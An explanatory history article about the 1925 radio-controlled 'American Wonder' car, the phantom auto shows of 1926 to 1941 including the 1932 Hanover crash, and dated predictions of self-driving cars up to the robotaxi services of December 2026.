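# The 1925 radio-controlled car "American Wonder" and a century of driverless-car promises

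## The 1925 demonstration in Manhattan and how the car was controlled

The American Wonder was a radio-controlled car that the Houdina Radio Control Company, a New York radio equipment firm, ran through Manhattan traffic on 27 July 1925 with nobody in the driver's seat. An operator in a car behind it worked its steering, clutch, brake and gears by radio. The car swerved along Broadway and Fifth Avenue, hit a car full of cameramen and kept going. Histories of self-driving cars often begin with this run, then give a long list of missed dates for the arrival of driverless cars. People who doubt that autonomous AI is near sometimes cite that list as evidence.

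Much of the confusion about the car comes from the word "driverless", which can describe any car with nobody at the controls inside it, whether remote-controlled or self-driving. With remote control, a person outside the car makes every driving decision and sends it as a signal. A self-driving car senses the road with its own equipment and decides how to steer, brake and accelerate.

The American Wonder was driverless and operated by remote control. It was not self-driving even in a crude sense, because it had no way to detect a kerb or another vehicle. If the operator following behind had looked away, the car would have continued on its last settings until it hit something. A robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers with no human driver aboard, is also driverless, so it is easy to put the two on one timeline.

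### Radio control before 1925

Radio control was already a quarter of a century old by 1925. Nikola Tesla obtained a patent in 1898 on a system for steering torpedoes and other craft by radio, and built working models, according to *Tesla's Early Work With Radio Controlled Vessels* (The Electrical Experimenter, 1916). Some onlookers at the American Wonder demonstration remembered John Hays Hammond Jr.'s radio-controlled ships, according to *Radio Auto* (Time, 10 August 1925).

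Radio-controlled cars were running by 1921. In June of that year a New Zealand newspaper printed a photograph of an inventor named Glavin walking beside a radio-controlled electric car on the roof of a New York hotel (Otago Witness' *Wireless Driven Automobile* (1921)). That summer the US Army had a radio-controlled three-wheeler at McCook Field, its aviation engineering base in Dayton, Ohio. *Numbers, please! 5.9 kg radio for early semi-autonomous vehicles* (heise online) dates the public demonstration on Dayton's Main Street to October 1921, with a signals officer controlling the car from another one behind it. But a Washington newspaper had already reported a street run on 6 August, so October cannot have been the first outing. Either date rules out the guess in Jalopnik's *The Man Who Tested The First Driverless Car In 1925* that Houdina's was the first test of a remote-controlled driverless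 car.

### Two keys and a ratchet

The rear car carried two ordinary 10-watt transmitters, one on a wavelength of 178 metres and the other on 103 metres (about 1.7 and 2.9 megahertz). Each had its own telegraph key on a small shelf at the right of the dashboard. This is the passenger's side of an American car, so the person working the keys was presumably not the driver. The front car had two receivers and a loop aerial in its tonneau, the rear passenger compartment. Relays there switched current to small motors and solenoids (electromagnets that pull a rod) attached to the car's controls. The receivers did not need to be very sensitive, since the two cars would seldom be more than several hundred feet apart.

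The operator selected a control with the first key and activated it with the second. Each dot on 178 metres energised a magnet, which pushed a ratchet forward one notch and moved the selector switch to its next contact. The ignition came on as soon as the switch reached it, but the other controls did not work until the operator sent a dot on 103 metres, which connected the battery to the selected control. This second step prevented the switch from sounding the horn and working the brake every time it passed their contacts.

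Pulling away from the kerb took nine selections. The car began with its clutch out and its brake on.

| Selector switch at | Second key | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignition | no press | A solenoid closed the ignition switch |
| Gas | tap | A solenoid opened the throttle valve in the carburettor |
| Starter | hold | The starting motor turned until the engine caught and the operator let go |
| Brake | tap | The brake came off |
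| Clutch | tap | A motor let the clutch in slowly and the car moved off |
| Steer left | press | The car pulled out towards the middle of the road |
| Clutch | tap | The motor disengaged the clutch |
| High gear | tap | A large solenoid pulled the gear lever back into high |
| Clutch | tap | The engine took up the drive again |

No step in this sequence puts the car into a low gear, and the wiring diagram the radio press published that autumn labels only reverse, second and high. Somebody presumably left the lever in a lower gear before the demonstration started.

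The weak point was the ratchet, which moved in only one direction. The diagram labels eleven circuits: horn, gas, starter, lights, clutch, brake, steer right, steer left and the three gear positions. Ignition makes twelve. If the switch had exactly those twelve contacts, arranged in a ring, it would take one pulse to move forward one contact but eleven to move back one, because the ratchet would have to go all the way round.

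Now suppose that the two steering contacts sat next to each other, as their labels do in the diagram, and that the operator has just steered one way and needs to steer the other. Going from the first steering contact to the second costs him one pulse, but going from the second to the first costs him eleven. At five pulses a second, a moderate speed on a telegraph key, eleven pulses take 2.2 seconds. A car at 15 miles an hour covers 22 feet every second, so it travels about 48 feet before he can even touch the second key. (The pulse rate and the speed are assumptions, since the 1925 accounts give neither.)

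The brake had the same problem. It was an average of six pulses away from the other eleven contacts, or about 26 feet of travel at the same speeds, not counting the time the operator needed to notice the danger. A routine start was also slow. The operator selected the clutch three times, with another control in between, and each return to the clutch took a full turn of the switch. The two returns took 24 pulses, or nearly five seconds of keying, while the car was already rolling into the street.

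The operator also had to keep count of the dots himself, because the front car had receivers but no transmitter and could not send back the switch's position. If the receiver missed a dot or picked up a stray one, every later choice would be off by one contact, and the operator would find out when the wrong control moved. The builders knew outside signals were a risk, so they tuned the receivers as sharply as they could and set the relays to respond only to fairly strong signals. Up to that autumn, they had no trouble from other stations.

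The Army's engineers had a better switch four years earlier. The Oregon Daily Journal's *This Active Little 3-Wheeled Car* (1921) describes a selector that decoded a different combination of dots and dashes for each control. When the operator pressed a button, an automatic transmitter sent the right combination, and the control on the car responded in less than a second. The Army car had twelve controls, as many as the American Wonder on the count above, but its operator could reach any of them without stepping through the others or keeping count. The newspaper was probably repeating what the base had told it, so the actual response may have been slower, but the principle is sound. Houdina's firm may have chosen the plain ratchet because it was cheaper and easier to build.

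### The run of 27 July 1925

The New York Times published the fullest contemporary account, which Jalopnik quotes at length. Francis P. Houdina, the head of the company, stood on the running board of the empty car, ready to grab the wheel. John Alexander, also of the company, rode in the second car and worked the transmitters, so the demonstration needed three people if someone else was driving that car.

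The engine started, the horn blew and the gears shifted, and a crowd gathered. Then the car set off down Broadway, careening from left to right. It went around Columbus Circle and south on Fifth Avenue. It nearly ran down two trucks and a milk wagon, which pulled onto the kerbs. At 47th Street Houdina lunged for the steering wheel, too late to stop the car from hitting the fender of an automobile full of cameramen. At 43rd Street it barely missed a fire engine. The police advised Houdina to postpone his experiments. The crew drove the car back up Broadway, apparently by hand, and then ran it by radio again along the drives of Central Park.

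The newspaper blamed a loose housing around the steering shaft, which kept the apparatus that turned the shaft from gripping it properly. That would be enough to explain the swerving. When a steering motor slips, the car responds late or not at all, and an operator watching from behind is likely to overcorrect and then have to reverse the correction. The one-way selector, a weakness of the design, would have made that reversal slower. But no report mentions the selector as a cause, and nobody seems to have recorded which keys Alexander pressed or when, so whether it contributed to the crash is unknown.

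Accounts of the demonstration disagree on several details, including the car's direction on Broadway. In the Times' account, the car went down Broadway to Columbus Circle, across to Fifth Avenue, then south past 47th and 43rd Streets. This route fits the map if the run began north of the circle, which is at 59th Street. In some later accounts, the car went up Broadway instead. That version may come from the drive back, or from an assumption that the car started at the company's office near 42nd Street.

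The car was going south on Fifth Avenue, so the collision at 47th Street came before the near miss with the fire engine at 43rd. Time puts the near miss first. Discover's *The 'Driverless' Car Era Began More Than 90 Years Ago* says the demonstration ended with the collision, although it also quotes the Times' sentence about the further run in Central Park. A Pennsylvania newspaper correctly reported in a headline the next day that the radio-driven car hit a sedan and kept going.

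It is unclear whether police escorted the car on the run that ended in the crash. Time reported that motorcycle police accompanied it down Fifth Avenue on that run, but the passages that Jalopnik quotes from the Times mention only the police advice to stop. A second New York run, on 1 August, certainly had a motorcycle escort. Time's report came out nine days after that and may have merged the two runs.

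Later writers usually identify the car as a 1926 Chandler, and some call it a sedan. Time described an empty touring car, which in 1925 meant an open body with a folding top. Time and the technical description from that November both placed the radio equipment in the tonneau, a word that suits an open car much better than a closed one. Later writers may have called it a sedan because they confused it with the other car in the collision. A 1926 model could have been on the road in 1925, since American manufacturers often put a model on sale before the year it was named for.

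### Houdina and Houdini

A week before the run, on 20 July, the escape artist Harry Houdini went to the company's office at 1476 Broadway to complain that it was trading on his name, and broke a chandelier in a scuffle. The New York Times' *Summons Out for Houdini* (1925) reports that he had been receiving the firm's bills and letters, and that he said he picked up a chair only to defend himself. The disorderly conduct case against him failed when George Young, the company's secretary, did not turn up in court.

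Houdina denied any intention of using Houdini's name. He told The New York Times that his process was genuine and that a link with a magician would make it look like a trick (*Houdini Subpoenaed Waiting to Broadcast*, 1925). A rumour of a hidden driver did follow the firm on its later tours, though hiding someone in an open touring car would have been difficult.

It is doubtful that "Houdina" was anybody's real name. *A new twist in Houdini vs. Houdina* (2013), a post on the Houdini blog Wild About Harry, calls it fictitious. The post also reports that the man's son told the magic historian Dean Carnegie that the two sides had staged the whole quarrel. The blogger found this hard to reconcile with the court case. A reader added that Houdini had described the fight as real in a private letter to a friend on 30 July 1925, when he had no obvious reason to keep up a pretence. The letter is decent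 evidence against the staging claim, but it has no bearing on the name. The son's word counts for more on that question, because a man is likely to know whether his father used an alias.

The name Francis Houdina appears in the newspapers only between June 1925 and July 1928, which slightly supports the idea that it was an alias he took up for the business and dropped afterwards. The dates would also fit an obscure man whose business failed. Other retellings treat the name as his own.

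The evidence for his Army service is even weaker. Later accounts describe him as a former Army electrical engineer, which would link the American Wonder to the car at Dayton. In July 1925 The New York Times described him as an electrical engineer and inventor but did not mention the Army, and the selector in his car was cruder than the Army's. According to a rival story, which no document supports, two young men from Kaukauna, Wisconsin, built the car and made up both the name and the service record. Most of his usual biography is unsupported, though this does not affect how the car worked.

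### What the company promised

The Times' report of the July 1925 run ended with the company's plan to cross the continent once the technology was perfected, and the radio press was still announcing a transcontinental trip in November. The company took the car to Boston in October and ran it along Commonwealth Avenue, but Jalopnik found no sign of how far the larger tour went.

None of these accounts predicted cars that would drive themselves. Houdina described his invention to The New York Times as a device for controlling one car by radio from another, and the technical description that November covered keys, relays and interference. Time ended its report by looking back to Hammond's ships. The Oregon Daily Journal had made the boldest predictions four years earlier, in an article on the Army car that imagined huge tanks full of TNT rolling up to enemy lines and radio-controlled haulage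 inside large factories. A person at a transmitter would have controlled those machines too.

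## The phantom auto shows, 1926 to 1941

The Houdina company took its show beyond New York and Boston, but the tour went badly. In January 1927 Houdina reportedly left Indianapolis without paying some of his workers, and a story spread that someone hidden in the car had been driving it. The next month two young men from Kaukauna, Wisconsin, who had also not been paid, reportedly took some of the equipment, which ended up with their local police. Meanwhile, Chicago police were looking into Arthur L. Grayson, a man at the company who had done business under several names.

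The two young men are presumably the pair behind the rival story that two Kaukauna men built the American Wonder. They may well have known the equipment, but that doesn't show they designed it. Grayson's aliases make it a little easier to believe that "Houdina" was also an alias. The hidden-driver story is hard to judge. It surfaced just after the company had left its employees unpaid, which gave them a motive to spread it. But by then the company may have replaced the open car used in Manhattan with one that could hide somebody.

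By this time the press was calling such vehicles phantom cars. On 8 December 1926 the Milwaukee Sentinel announced that one would "haunt" the city's streets that day and might "sass" a policeman (quoted in Esselborn, *Auto-Mobilities*, 2020). Achen Motor, a local car distributor, put on the show. Later writers often credit Houdina with this car, but the newspaper reports name neither him nor his company. The link is an inference from what the car could do. The company was in Indianapolis a month later and apparently had two Wisconsin men working for it, which supports the inference.

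The case for a link to Houdina is much weaker in Fredericksburg, Virginia, where a phantom auto ran at the town's Bigger Bargain Day on 25 June 1932. Discover treats that car as a variation on Houdina's, but again the newspaper reports do not mention him, and his name had not appeared in the press for almost four years. A showman called J. J. Lynch is a better guess for the operator. The Drive's *The Untold History of the First Driverless Car Crash* reports that he was performing in Washington, some 50 miles away, by that summer, and in Delaware and Pennsylvania in July.

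### The other operators

Houdina may have had competitors as early as February 1927. Detroit Public Library's *Crowd watching demonstration of Chevrolet remote-controlled automobile* (1927), a photograph from that month, captures a street show in New Orleans, far from the company's troubles in the Midwest.

Maurice Francill, whose real name was Francis Cowgill, was a former vaudeville juggler and wire-walker from Ohio. He controlled his cars with a hand-held transmitter instead of from a second car. Over six days in Cincinnati in January 1928, he gave 18 driverless car exhibitions and sent a streetcar eight blocks with no crew, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *A ‘Wireless Wizard’ Showed Cincinnati Driverless Cars*.

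A year later Francill was advertising control of four cars at once, each doing something different, with one transmitter on one wavelength. The San Antonio Express's *"Radio Wizard" to Appear Here* (1929) called this a riddle that only he could explain. Selector switches like the one in the American Wonder could have done it. If all four cars counted the same radio pulses, but the fifth switch position worked the horn in one car and the starter in another, five pulses would sound the first car's horn and start the second car's engine. Nobody seems to have recorded whether Francill did it this way.

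R. L. Mack, a former naval radio operator, showed a radio-controlled car in Los Angeles in the autumn of 1927. His device clamped onto the steering column of any car. Gloria Hall, a stunt pilot advertised as "Radio Girl", toured with it from 1929, controlling the car from another car or an aeroplane. She was still appearing in 1939.

Lynch became the best known of them, although he was not an engineer. He had left school after the fifth grade, then wrestled steers at rodeos and performed stunts in silent films until a stunt car crushed his leg in 1928. Robert E. Autrey, a radio engineer with patents on the radio control of cars and aeroplanes, invented Lynch's equipment. Autrey ran their first press demonstrations, with Lynch as his assistant.

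Autrey and Lynch made their public debut at Houston's airport on 29 May 1931, before 5,000 people. They controlled a Ford from a truck parked in the middle of the field, then one aeroplane from another. Autrey lost control of the aeroplane once in fifteen minutes, when the distance between the two aircraft exceeded his radio's half-mile range. The controlled aeroplane carried a licensed pilot, as the rules required. The two men parted soon afterwards, and Lynch went on with the cars alone.

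### How a show paid its way

Spectators usually watched for free because local businesses covered the costs in return for publicity. Lynch's business manager, William Rogge, arrived about a week early to find sponsors. For the show at Hanover, Pennsylvania, in the summer of 1932, one dealer lent a Chrysler to run with nobody inside and another lent a Dodge to follow it. Other firms supplied batteries, tyres and ice cream. Lynch brought only his radio equipment, which he valued at $12,000 and could fit to an ordinary new car in about three hours. The day before the show, both cars stood in the Chrysler dealer's showroom, where people could inspect them and perhaps buy one.

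The main sponsor was often a newspaper, which covered the show heavily. The Yonkers Herald-Statesman, which arranged Lynch's visit in 1936, ran at least seven front-page articles about it. Much of what survives about the phantom autos is coverage of this kind, which documents how the shows were promoted but is poor evidence of how well the equipment worked.

The praise for the cars deserves even less trust. The San Antonio Express, which was bringing Francill to town, told readers that he had chosen Studebakers for their mechanical refinements. He had recently done the same act in Chicago with De Sotos, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Wizard Controls* (1929), and in Cincinnati he had used Willys cars. In each city he used the make his sponsor was selling. Lynch was no more reliable on this point. He claimed in 1935 to have worked with the carmaker Nash for four years, but he had used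 a Chrysler at Hanover during that period.

Dealers had been drawing crowds with trick cars for years. *Planet of Peril (49)* (Peril, 2026) describes talking cars that toured showrooms and motor shows from the early 1920s, including a Studebaker that greeted visitors by name and told their fortunes. At least some of these acts probably used a hidden person with a microphone, so anyone who had seen a talking car had good reason to suspect that a phantom auto had a hidden driver.

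The operators used that suspicion for publicity. Lynch offered up to $5,000 to anyone who could find a person operating his car from inside. Nobody ever collected, but that proves little if Lynch was the judge. Francill promised to let spectators work the transmitter, which was a better test because a hidden driver could not know which control a spectator would choose. The strongest evidence that Lynch's car was empty comes from the day he lost control of it.

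### The crash at Hanover

About 3,000 people gathered at Forney Field, an airfield outside Hanover, on 31 July 1932. (The date follows from a show planned for York on 2 August, two days after the crash. The mayor withdrew permission for it.) The two o'clock run, with the car controlled from another car, was a warm-up for the main attraction at four, when Lynch would control the car from an aeroplane 1,000 feet up.

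Crowd control had already failed. The highway patrol was busy with a protest by unemployed veterans in a nearby town, and the Boy Scouts Rogge had recruited instead never turned up. Spectators stood packed around the hangars, close to the two cars but facing away from them to watch the flying. A state aeronautics official set off to tell Lynch to move the cars into the open field before starting. Before the official reached him, Lynch climbed into the Dodge, sounded its horn, called to people to make way and sent the signal to start the Chrysler.

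The Chrysler shot forward into the crowd. It was supposed to do 7 miles an hour but reached as much as 30, and it struck nearly a dozen people. It knocked down sixteen-year-old Walter Weaver, and Lynch, chasing it in the Dodge, ran over him. Weaver's skull was fractured. The Chrysler also broke a man's arm and leg, carried another man along on its bonnet and hit a pram so hard that the baby flew out. Onlookers kept closing in behind it to stare, so Lynch had to stop repeatedly and fell further behind.

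The car crossed ploughed fields and a cornfield, jumped a four-foot stream and came out on the dirt airstrips. There Lynch finally got close enough to try the signal to cut the engine, but it didn't work. The Chrysler stopped only when it rammed a parked car and pushed it into another. Its wheels were still spinning when a spectator climbed in and switched it off. The run lasted about seven minutes. According to The Drive, many people thought it was part of the act.

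The car kept going when it lost the signal, because its engine ran until a radio command cut it off. In a safer design, the transmitter sends a continuous signal that holds a relay closed, and when the signal fades, a spring opens the relay and cuts the ignition. Electric trains of the time already had a version of this in the dead man's handle, which shuts off the power when the driver lets go. With a continuous signal, though, every burst of interference would interrupt a showman's demonstration by stopping the car.

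The American Wonder had the same flaw, but Houdina could reach its wheel. There was a pilot in the aeroplane at Houston, but nobody was aboard at Hanover.

Loss of range cannot be the whole explanation, because the car was going too fast from the moment it started, when Lynch was right beside it. He testified that a local mechanic had limited the carburettor to 7 miles an hour and that his radio could neither speed the car up nor slow it down, so the fault had to be a mechanical defect in the Chrysler. He could not say what it was.

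Distance may not have broken the radio link. Autrey's equipment had worked at up to half a mile the year before, and a car doing 30 miles an hour takes a minute to cover that. Radio carries further between two aeroplanes than between two cars on the ground, so the range at Hanover may have been much shorter. But the cut-off signal also failed when Lynch had nearly caught up. The Drive suggests that he was still too far away or that the rough ride had shaken the receivers loose, and the second explanation seems at least as likely.

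Police arrested Lynch and Rogge for assault and battery and for aggravated assault and battery with an automobile. At a hearing on 11 August, Lynch said that he alone had been in charge of the car, and the justice of the peace acquitted Rogge. The justice then adjourned to consult a radio expert, whose advice never became public. On 26 August he dropped all charges against Lynch for "lack of sufficient evidence". The Drive suggests that the court could not show the intent or recklessness that such a charge required. Weaver survived. He died 26 years later in a state mental hospital, and his death certificate recorded brain trauma.

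A newspaper in Altoona, Pennsylvania, advertised Lynch's next show the morning after the first hearing. While he was still on bail, Uniontown announced that its mayor would ride in the control car. Neither town's announcement mentioned the crash in Hanover, and Lynch's later publicity left it out too. He had told the court that he had given about 150 shows without an incident. The Drive found no press mention of the crash after the case ended. The American Wonder had hit the cameramen's car seven years earlier, although The Drive's title calls the Hanover crash the first by a driverless car.

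### From phantom to safety teacher

In the years after Hanover, Lynch started calling himself "Captain", and the Phantom Car became the Magic Car. He took it to Australia in 1934. The Manawatu Herald's *Feast in Melbourne* (1934) announced that he would control it from an air force plane at a charity barbecue with twenty roast bullocks. At home he increasingly promoted the act as a lesson in road safety. Towns put the car at the centre of "safety parades", and Lynch lectured in high schools with the backing of local police. He also claimed to represent the National Safety Crusades, which he may have invented, since the name turns up only in connection with his own appearances.

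Audiences heard that the car never jumped a yellow light and always turned left from the correct lane, and that human drivers should do the same. Before Lynch's last known show, at Orange, Texas, the local newspaper said the lesson was that "wrecks are not the fault of the automobiles, but of the drivers". Lynch had argued the opposite in his defence at Hanover, where he blamed the automobile. The demonstration was also circular. The car was supposed to set an example for human drivers, but it followed the rules only because a person in the car behind was following them.

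Others besides Lynch were in this business. The Auckland Star's *Driverless Car* (1936) reprinted a New York report about an advertising agency that ran an empty convertible through Manhattan during a city safety campaign. This time the control car went in front, with the operator in its back seat. Other drivers cut in between the two cars three times without causing a crash. Two motorcycle policemen could not think of an offence but took the party to the station anyway, then let them go. The report described the convertible as probably the first radio-controlled car in busy New York traffic. Its writer had apparently never heard of the American Wonder, which had been there eleven years earlier.

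The show at Orange took place on 6 December 1941, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to The Drive, wartime limits on the use of motor vehicles then ended the act. Lynch demonstrated the car until 1949, according to another account. The earlier date seems more likely because it is tied to a specific place and day, and because by the mid-1940s he was touring schools and fairs with a bow and arrow. That act was also a safety lesson, so someone may have confused the two. He may still have given a few car shows after the war.

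### What the showmen said about the future

Neither Lynch nor any of his sponsors is known to have said that ordinary cars would one day drive themselves. When Lynch took questions from the public at Yonkers in 1936, one person asked whether driverless cars would ever be on the roads, and another asked whether he was developing a "Magic Eye" that would stop a car when its beam touched a human being. Such a device would have been closer to a self-driving car than anything in the show, because it would have let a car detect what was in front of it. The Drive quotes both questions but no answer from Lynch.

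The other operators made predictions about different things. Francill said in Cincinnati in 1928 that women would someday carry a wireless telephone in their handbags and see their homes through it, and that radio would run every household appliance. He gave no year. Autrey predicted that radio would send tanks and aeroplanes full of explosives over enemy lines.

Esselborn argues that the phantom autos seemed to show a safer future, because people blamed drivers for most accidents and the cars appeared not to need them. The questions at Yonkers suggest that some spectators saw them that way. But Lynch asked people to drive better, which assumes that they would keep driving. It was General Motors that presented automatic driving to a mass audience and gave a year for it, in its 1939 Futurama exhibit.

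## Dated predictions of self-driving cars and what came of them, 1939 to 2026

General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair carried visitors in moving chairs over a giant model of America as it might look in 1960. According to the company's 1940 film *To New Horizons*, automatic radio control kept the cars on the model's motorways a safe distance apart, and curved lane edges helped their human drivers stay in lane. Norman Bel Geddes, who designed the exhibit, went further in his book *Magic Motorways* (1940), predicting that equipment in the cars and roads of 1960 would make up for human mistakes.

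A dated prediction names a capability and a year by which it will exist, so anyone can later check it. The ten below are a selection, so the share that failed does not measure how often such predictions fail in general. Several were goals or company targets set by people with some power over the result, which ought to have made them easier to meet.

| Made | By | Promise | Due | What existed by then | Verdict |
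| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | General Motors | Motorways where radio keeps cars a safe distance apart | 1960 | Cruise control on a few models, with no sensing of the car ahead | Missed |
| 1960 | RCA and General Motors | Guide-wire roads in commercial use | 1975 | Test tracks | Missed |
| 1991 | US Congress | A first fully automated road or test track | 1997 | A demonstration on 7.6 miles of motorway in San Diego | Met |
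| 2008 | General Motors | Driverless cars on the road | 2018 | GM test cars with staff at the wheel; a small paid service from Waymo | Narrowly missed |
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people able to experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Volunteers riding in Phoenix, with staff at the wheel | Nearly met |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Driver assistance that needed a watchful driver | Missed |
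| 2016 | Ford | Robotaxis in high volume, with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Test cars with staff at the wheel | Missed |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | A fleet of several hundred cars | Missed |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None | Missed |
| 2024 | Elon Musk, Tesla | The Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, ready for 2027 | End of 2026 | Paid rides in Texas from September 2026 | Met |

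The promises that came true or came close were mostly about a first example of something, while those that failed badly were mostly about quantity or a product anyone could buy.

### Wires and magnets in the road

The engineers who first tried to build something like Futurama put much of the equipment in the road, including the guide wire, a cable under the lane that carries an alternating current. Two coils at the front of the car, one on each side, pick up the wire's magnetic field. If the car drifts left, the right-hand coil is closer to the wire and its signal grows stronger. A motor then turns the wheels to the right until the two signals match.

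In October 1957, the electronics company RCA and Nebraska's roads department tested an electronic road on 400 feet of public highway outside Lincoln. Circuits under the surface detected any metal vehicle above them and measured its speed. Signals from the road operated lights and buzzers in the test cars as substitutes for automatic steering and brakes. In 1960 RCA let reporters try a more complete version on its track at Princeton, New Jersey. At the time, the system was expected to be in commercial use by 1975. Britain's Road Research Laboratory got a Citroën to follow a cable at 80 miles an hour in the 1960s, but the government had withdrawn its funding by the mid-1970s.

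Steering along a wire worked well enough, but a wire marks only the lane, and circuits that detect metal will miss a pedestrian or a fallen branch. It was also unclear who would pay first, since the coils in cars and the wires in roads were useless without each other, and the United States had about 3.5 million miles of road in 1960.

Congress revived the idea in a 1991 transport law, which set the goal of an automated road or test track by 1997. In August 1997, eight Buicks followed magnets in the surface of Interstate 15 in San Diego, about 21 feet apart. At 60 miles an hour a car covers that distance in a quarter of a second, too quickly for a human driver to react, so the cars exchanged their speed and braking by radio. The demonstration met the goal on time, though a test track with no public traffic would also have met it. The federal transport department dropped the programme the next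 year in favour of driver aids that worked on ordinary roads.

### Cameras, lasers and learned perception

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had meanwhile fitted a van with cameras instead of modifying the road. Computers of the 1980s were far too slow to analyse whole video images, so the van's computers used a simple mathematical model of the road's curvature and the van's position in the lane to predict where the lane markings would appear in the next image. They searched only those small areas, corrected the model by the difference between the predicted and actual positions, and repeated the process for the next image. In 1987 the van reached about 60 miles an hour on a stretch of autobahn closed to other traffic.

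In 1995 a Mercedes saloon from the same group drove from Munich to Denmark in normal traffic, at up to 109 miles an hour. A person had to intervene about every 9 kilometres on average. That summer a Carnegie Mellon University car steered itself for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile trip across America, while a researcher worked the pedals. A person steered the remaining 51 miles or so. Motorways are also easier for a car to steer on than other roads, because they have clear markings, gentle curves and no cross traffic.

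The next push came from the US military. In 2000 Congress set a goal, also missed, that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered prizes to speed development. In its first desert race, in March 2004, the best entrant covered less than 8 miles of a 142-mile course. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

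The 2005 winner, Stanford University's Stanley, followed a mapped route by satellite positioning and measured the ground ahead with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. The lidar could judge the surface only about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for stopping at speed. So the software learned what the ground that the lidar had found flat looked like to the camera, and marked similar-looking ground further off as safe. It kept relearning as the desert changed colour. In the last race, in 2007, six vehicles finished a course among other moving cars on the streets of a disused air base, with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

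Google hired several leading people from these teams and began its own project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016. Since then, large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, have taken over most of the work of recognising objects and predicting what those objects will do. The networks increasingly choose the car's path as well. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras alone (Condon, 2026, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*).

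Programmers who write driving rules have to anticipate hazards such as a mattress in the road. A network trained on enough driving may cope with hazards nobody listed, but nobody can predict all its mistakes, so most of the evidence for its safety has to come from miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the research institute RAND calculated in 2016 how many miles that takes. If human drivers have *r* fatal accidents per mile, the chance that they would cover *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. With *r* at 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than people. A few impressive drives are therefore little help in predicting when a service will be fit to run without staff.

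### The company targets

In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters, the company's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that people would be able to "experience" such cars within five years. Whether he was right depends on what "experience" means. Waymo invited Phoenix residents to apply for rides in April 2017, before his deadline, but an employee sat at the wheel. It opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the general public there in October 2020, three years late. General Motors had told reporters in January 2008 that driverless cars could be on the road around 2018, but its subsidiary Cruise was still testing with staff aboard when that year ended. Cruise later sold rides in San Francisco, lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and lost GM's funding a year later.

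Ford's promise for 2021 went the same way. Argo AI, the company that was developing the software for it, closed in 2022.

Waymo's missed target is more telling because a lack of working technology can't explain it. In March 2018, Waymo announced that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet in the first two years of production, starting in 2020. More than eight years later, it had a little over 4,000 cars of all makes.

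In April 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis for the following year, mostly by updating the software in Teslas already on the road. In October 2020, Tesla released a test version to a small group of customers, who had to supervise it. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, initially with safety staff in the cars.

Musk's predictions for the Cybercab were more accurate. At its unveiling in October 2024, he said it would be ready for 2027 and cost under $30,000, and admitted he had been a "little optimistic" in the past (Fortune, 2024). Paid rides began in Austin in September 2026. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) gives the price as $29,990, which is $10 below his limit, plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. By early December, Tesla had taken orders from selected customers but was still preparing the first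 deliveries.

His shorter forecasts are no more reliable. On 7 December 2025 he promised unsupervised Cybercabs in Austin "in three weeks", according to Fast Company. Tesla's safety figures for its driverless service start on 22 January 2026, which suggests that cars without a supervisor aboard came about a month late. The Cybercabs took nine months instead of three weeks. In January he expected regulators in Europe and China to approve Tesla's supervised driving system by February, and in December he hoped for both approvals that month, as 刘 reported in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026).

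### Robotaxis in December 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. According to a monitoring site that Condon quotes, it had more than 4,000 cars without safety drivers in 14 cities in September. Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* and says the company does not publish exact fleet sizes. Waymo opens each city in stages. In Dallas, it first carried nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list, then let in everyone else in August, six months after the start (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In October, it announced almost 250 square miles of new territory across five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

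The best ride figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. In November, Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving across the country after a ban in California (AFP, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026).

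Waymo's crash record looks good in two studies. Each has a flaw, but their agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driving, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. A team at Hunter College in New York, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, had reason to be stricter. Its first report, in July 2026, found Waymo less safe than New York's for-hire cars. Waymo pointed out errors, the team retracted the report, and the revised version found 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer with a serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). But Waymo has no passenger service in New York, so the report compares its driving in other cities with human driving in New York.

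Tesla's service is much smaller. It covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, and Cybercabs run in two of them, Austin and Dallas, with Miami due this month. In September Tesla had a little over 200 cars without safety drivers. In December it reported more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas and a total of over 10 million autonomous miles, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). It did not say how many of the 1,000 were carrying passengers. The Cybercab has no controls for staff to use. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that Tesla's older robotaxis in Austin also appeared to be running without staff by August. It is less clear whether every car in the other cities runs without staff.

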